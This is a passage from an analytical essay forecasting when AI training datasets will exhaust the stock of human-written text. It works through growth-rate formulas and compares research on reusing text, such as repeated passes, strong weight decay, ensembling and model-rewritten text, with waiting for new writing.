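If training datasets grow by a factor (G) of 1.5 a year, stock growth of 10 percent a year delays exhaustion enough that a forecast should include it. If G is 1.2, the same stock growth more than doubles the time to exhaustion, from 11.6 years to 24.4, because the dataset then grows less than twice as fast as the stock, measured in orders of magnitude per year.

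Slower growth in demand causes much of the delay by itself. Cutting G, the factor by which datasets grow each year, from 2.4 to 1.2 postpones exhaustion by 9.2 years even if the stock of text doesn't grow. Stock growth of 5 percent a year then adds another 4.2 years. The slowdown gives new text time to accumulate, but that text adds more delay than the slowdown itself only when stock growth is near the top of its range.

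New writing postpones exhaustion by years only if the largest dataset grows slowly for years. Suppose instead that it stayed at 36 trillion tokens from April 2025 until November 2026 and then grew 2.4-fold a year again. The pause itself would postpone exhaustion by about 19 months. The stock of text, growing 5 percent a year, would be 8 percent larger by the end of the pause. That would postpone exhaustion by only one more month, because the dataset would soon be growing quickly again.

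The record dataset size could also be flat because text is already scarce. If Alibaba and DeepSeek stopped near 35 trillion tokens because they could find no more text worth using, then the effective stock for one company is about that size rather than 300 trillion. They would already have exhausted their stock, and their datasets of human text could grow only as fast as it does. At 5 percent a year, that is less than 2 trillion tokens annually. DeepSeek's use of near-identical datasets for two very different models fits this explanation, but the K2 Team's decision to leave part of its corpus unused when training its flagship does not.

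The evidence up to April 2025 supports the first row of the table. Later evidence points to slower growth, but estimates of how much slower vary. The disclosed totals alone would put G at 1.2 or below, Alibaba's statement about Qwen3.5 suggests a higher value, and computation suggests 1.6 to 2.2. About 1.5 is a reasonable guess for the largest datasets overall. For human text alone, 1.2 is plausible, given how much synthetic text some developers now use.

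The size of one leading undisclosed dataset would help show how fast training datasets are growing. If the largest dataset of human text in November 2026 held about 140 trillion tokens, growth had continued at 2.4-fold a year and new writing still barely delayed the exhaustion of training data. About 68 trillion tokens would mean growth of 1.5-fold a year, and 48 trillion would mean 1.2-fold.

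## Experiments on reusing text, compared with waiting for new text

Developers short of new text can try to get more out of the text they already have. In experiments on small models, better training methods and machine rewriting helped as much as having 1.3 to about 5 times as much text. Such a gain multiplies the effective stock only once. In the worked example with 5 percent stock growth, doubling the effective stock postpones exhaustion by 0.84 years and multiplying it by 5 postpones exhaustion by 1.95 years, while the stock growth itself adds only 0.23 years.

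The conversion follows from the crossing formula. Multiplying the stock by m widens the gap by log m, and the dataset closes 0.359 OOM of the gap each year, so

extra time = log m / (log G − log(1 + g)).

For m = 2, the delay is 0.301/0.359, or 0.84 years, regardless of how much text exists. If the stock of text grows 5 percent a year, it takes 14 years to double. A method that doubles the value of existing text is therefore equivalent to 14 years of new writing, but it postpones exhaustion by only about ten months.

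### Rereading the same text

Epoch AI bases its allowance for reused text on *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on web text. Some models were trained on their text once, and others were trained on a smaller amount many times. In the largest comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes through 44 billion tokens. Its loss on text held back from training was only 0.5 percent higher than that of an equally large model trained once on 178 billion tokens.

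From these runs they fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would do the same good as repeated text:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)),

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first and R\* is a constant that came out at about 15. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the text, sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times.

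Villalobos and colleagues estimated from this work a maximum gain of 3 to 15 times, but cut the top of the range to 5 because a 15-fold gain would take a very inefficient number of passes. Under the formula, a fivefold gain takes fewer than six passes and a 15-fold gain takes about 42. Another reason for the cap is that the formula assumes loss never rises with more passes, but Muennighoff and colleagues saw it rise midway through some runs, including runs of 44 passes.

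The 300 trillion tokens in the worked example already include a roughly 3.2-fold gain from reusing text, so applying that gain again would count it twice. The gain accounts for 1.4 of the 4.1 years until exhaustion.

Researchers still use four passes as a rule of thumb, and *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) repeats it. Two other papers from 2026 suggest that the safe number depends on the size of the model. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens. They found that rereading has a cost as well as a benefit, because the model starts to memorize its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else (overfitting). The simplest version of their formula adds a penalty to the loss of

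P × R × N/U,

where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. A model twice as large pays twice the penalty for the same rereading.

They then tested their formula against the older one. For 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed amount of computation, the older formula gave a model of 950 million parameters trained for seven passes over the data. Theirs gave a model of 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes, which better predicted text held back from training.

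Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that the maximum gain from repeating text shrinks as models grow. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, their fitted formula puts the maximum at about 5 times the text for a model of 600 million parameters, 3 times for one of 3 billion, and 1.6 times for one of 70 billion, the size of Chinchilla.

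A gain of 1.6 instead of 3.2 would halve the effective stock and bring exhaustion forward by ten months, more than three times the delay from 5 percent stock growth. But this estimate relies on a long extrapolation, because a model of 70 billion parameters is over a hundred times as large as any that Qin and colleagues trained. The 8.7-billion-parameter result from 2023 also suggests that the gain may fall more slowly.

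### More computation on a fixed amount of text

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation. They started with 200 million tokens of web text. Their baseline was to train larger models on repeated passes over the text, choosing the best number of passes for each size. This stopped working quite early, with a 1.4-billion-parameter model doing worse than a 600-million-parameter one.

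The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls the model's parameters towards zero to discourage memorization. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, performance kept improving as models got larger, and the best single model did as well as the baseline would have with 2.09 times as much text. Averaging the predictions of five such models, trained separately, raised that figure to 3.75 times.

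The paper's headline figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. For a single infinitely large model, the figure is 2.29.

The researchers repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar gains, which they expect to persist with more text. But 1.6 billion tokens is less than a hundred-thousandth of the effective stock. The method also takes a lot of computation. The 1.4-billion-parameter model had 140 times as many parameters as is compute-optimal for 200 million tokens and was trained on the text eight times, so it took about 1,100 times the computation of one compute-optimal pass. Training the same way on 300 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, some 800,000 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. If training computation kept growing fivefold a year, a developer could reach that scale in late 2032, well after the median exhaustion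 date.

Kim and colleagues also report a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency on mathematical text. They further trained an existing model on 4 billion tokens, and an ensemble of eight such models beat a single model trained on all 73 billion. The comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the model trained on 73 billion tokens kept its original settings. On the 4-billion-token set, reducing the batch size (the amount of text the model processes between adjustments) alone raised the average score from 30.6 to 34.5 percent.

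Xu and colleagues tried to improve on the gains from strong weight decay. They copied each passage, hid random tokens in the copy, and trained the model to predict the next token from both the original and the copy. Their models had 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 100 million to 400 million tokens, a small scale that they list as a limitation. The method helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text, again in the limit of an infinitely large model.

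Ni and colleagues project that a diffusion language model, the kind that fills in masked words, could reread a trillion tokens about 1,100 times before it got worse if it had 10 billion parameters. This doesn't mean that rereading would help as much as having 1,100 times the text. Xu and colleagues found that with ordinary weight decay, a diffusion model of 257 million parameters beat a conventional one, with a loss of 3.60 against 3.88. With strong weight decay, the conventional model did slightly better, with a loss of 3.42 against 3.48. Most of the diffusion model's advantage therefore probably came from poorly chosen settings in the conventional model.

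### Text generated from human text

A model can also rewrite human text, which creates new training text without people having to write more. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) describes SynPro, a system that rephrases documents and also converts them into other forms, such as a question with its answer.

A small language model rewrites the text. It is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for writing clearly, staying faithful to the source and producing text that the model in training has not yet learned. When the model in training stops improving, the system retrains the rewriter and generates a new batch.

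The SynPro experiments used models of 400 million, 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters, each trained on a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of text, or 0.8 billion to 4 billion tokens. They measured each model's score on nine question sets and calculated how much fresh text, used once, would have given the same score. By this measure, SynPro was equivalent to 3.4 to 5.2 times as much fresh text as simply repeating the original text.

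In another test, with 1.2 billion tokens and the smallest model, the figure was 8.6, but it is very sensitive to small differences in score. A model trained on 48 billion fresh tokens answered 51.2 percent of the questions correctly, and one trained on 61 billion answered 51.3 percent, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points corresponds to 13 billion tokens.

At the two larger sizes, SynPro beat models trained on the same amount of entirely fresh text, but I would not conclude from this that rewritten text is better than new text.

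On HellaSwag, a test of picking the most likely continuation of an everyday passage, SynPro's models scored lower in all five settings than the models trained on fresh text. SynPro's models did best on question sets such as CommonsenseQA, probably in part because SynPro had turned so much of their training text into questions and answers.

The experiments also benefit from some outside training data, because the rewriter's developers had trained it on far more text than these experiments allowed. The reward for faithfulness limits this effect. Yu and Xiong classed 96 percent of the reformatted passages as faithful to their source, compared with 35 percent before the reinforcement learning.

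Qin and colleagues are less hopeful about rewriting. At 20 tokens per parameter, they found that training on paraphrases beat repeating the original text only for very small models, and they project that paraphrasing becomes ineffective from about 7 billion parameters. They used an off-the-shelf paraphraser with no special training, which may explain part of the disagreement. Neither team trained a model large enough to settle the question.

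### What the gains would be worth

The table converts the main results into time, on the generous assumption that each would hold at full scale.

| Method | Gain over rereading | Years of new writing at 5% | Postpones exhaustion by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tokens, Xu and colleagues | 1.3 | 5 | 4 months |
| Strong weight decay, Kim and colleagues | 2.09 | 15 | 11 months |
| Five models averaged, Kim and colleagues | 3.75 | 27 | 1.6 years |
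| Rewritten text, Yu and Xiong | 3.4 to 5.2 | 25 to 34 | 1.5 to 2.0 years |

Hiding tokens gives a gain even when training already uses strong weight decay. The gains from the other methods probably overlap, because they all address the same problem, which is that a model learns less from text it has already seen. Using every method together would therefore probably give a smaller gain than multiplying the individual figures suggests.

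Even the smallest gain in the table postpones exhaustion longer than stock growth of 5 percent does. But the delay is always temporary, because the ratio of demand to stock still rises about 2.3-fold a year. A tenfold gain would buy 2.8 years and a hundredfold gain 5.6 years. To keep up, developers would have to find another 2.3-fold gain every year.

### Continuing improvement

Methods that keep improving have a different effect, because they lower the growth of demand itself. Suppose that each year a developer needs only 1/e as much text as the year before to get the same result. The formula becomes

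T = log(S₀/D₀) / (log G − log(1 + g) − log e).

| Yearly improvement (e) | Growth of demand | Years to exhaustion, fixed stock | Delay from 5% stock growth (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 3.9 | 0.23 |
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 0.29 |
| 1.25 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 18.7 | 6.8 |

Like any slowdown in demand, improvement also makes stock growth matter more. If e reached 2.3, text would never run out.

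Nobody has measured e, the rate at which better methods reduce the text needed for a given result, well. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by 0.4 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, with an interval from 0.1 to 0.8. They don't know how much of this comes from using less text. If the saving fell equally on model size and text, the text needed would shrink by 0.2 OOM a year, and exhaustion in the worked example would come after 9.3 years instead of 4.1. With the same equal split, it would come after 4.8 years at the bottom of the interval and never at the top.

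*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, found a slower pace. It combined training methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 and compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The computation needed for a given score fell by a factor of 1.57 a year. Splitting that saving equally gives an e of 1.25 and exhaustion after 5.6 years. However, the training runs were very small, and according to the essay, some improvements may only help at larger scale.

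Most of the gain came from better collections of text. This is a problem for anyone hoping to make the supply of text last longer, because many of those collections are better only in that their makers chose pages from Common Crawl more strictly, which makes each token more useful but leaves fewer of them. *pretraining progress is mostly data* describes this filtering as consuming a finite stock.

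Developers mostly used past improvements to build better models, and they kept collecting more text. They would have a stronger reason to use less text once it was scarce.

### Growth after exhaustion

Stock growth matters most after the largest dataset has caught up with the stock. From then on, datasets of human text can grow only as fast as the stock does. They double in about 23 years if the stock grows 3 percent a year, 14 years at 5 percent and 7 years at 10 percent.

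With the exponent that Qin and colleagues fitted, doubling the text removes about a quarter of the loss that comes from having too little of it. A developer used to getting that improvement in under a year would have to wait 14 years for the text to double at 5 percent annual growth.

Compound growth and fixed additions lead to nearly the same exhaustion date, but they differ in how long the stock then takes to double. If people kept adding 15 trillion tokens a year after exhaustion, doubling would take 24 years, ten years longer than with compound growth of 5 percent.

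Better methods could still increase the value of the text stock faster than new writing does. If methods improved by a factor of 1.25 a year, the value of the stock would double in 3.1 years with no new text and in 2.5 years with 5 percent growth. The stock's growth rate determines the rate of progress from human text only if methods stop improving.

New text can report what has happened since the old text was written, which no method of reuse can do. A model trained only on text from before an election cannot learn the result by rereading that text, and SynPro rewards its rewriter for adding nothing to the source. The percentage growth of the stock, g, hardly matters for this purpose. If old pages disappeared as fast as people published new ones, g would be zero, but the new pages would still report recent events.
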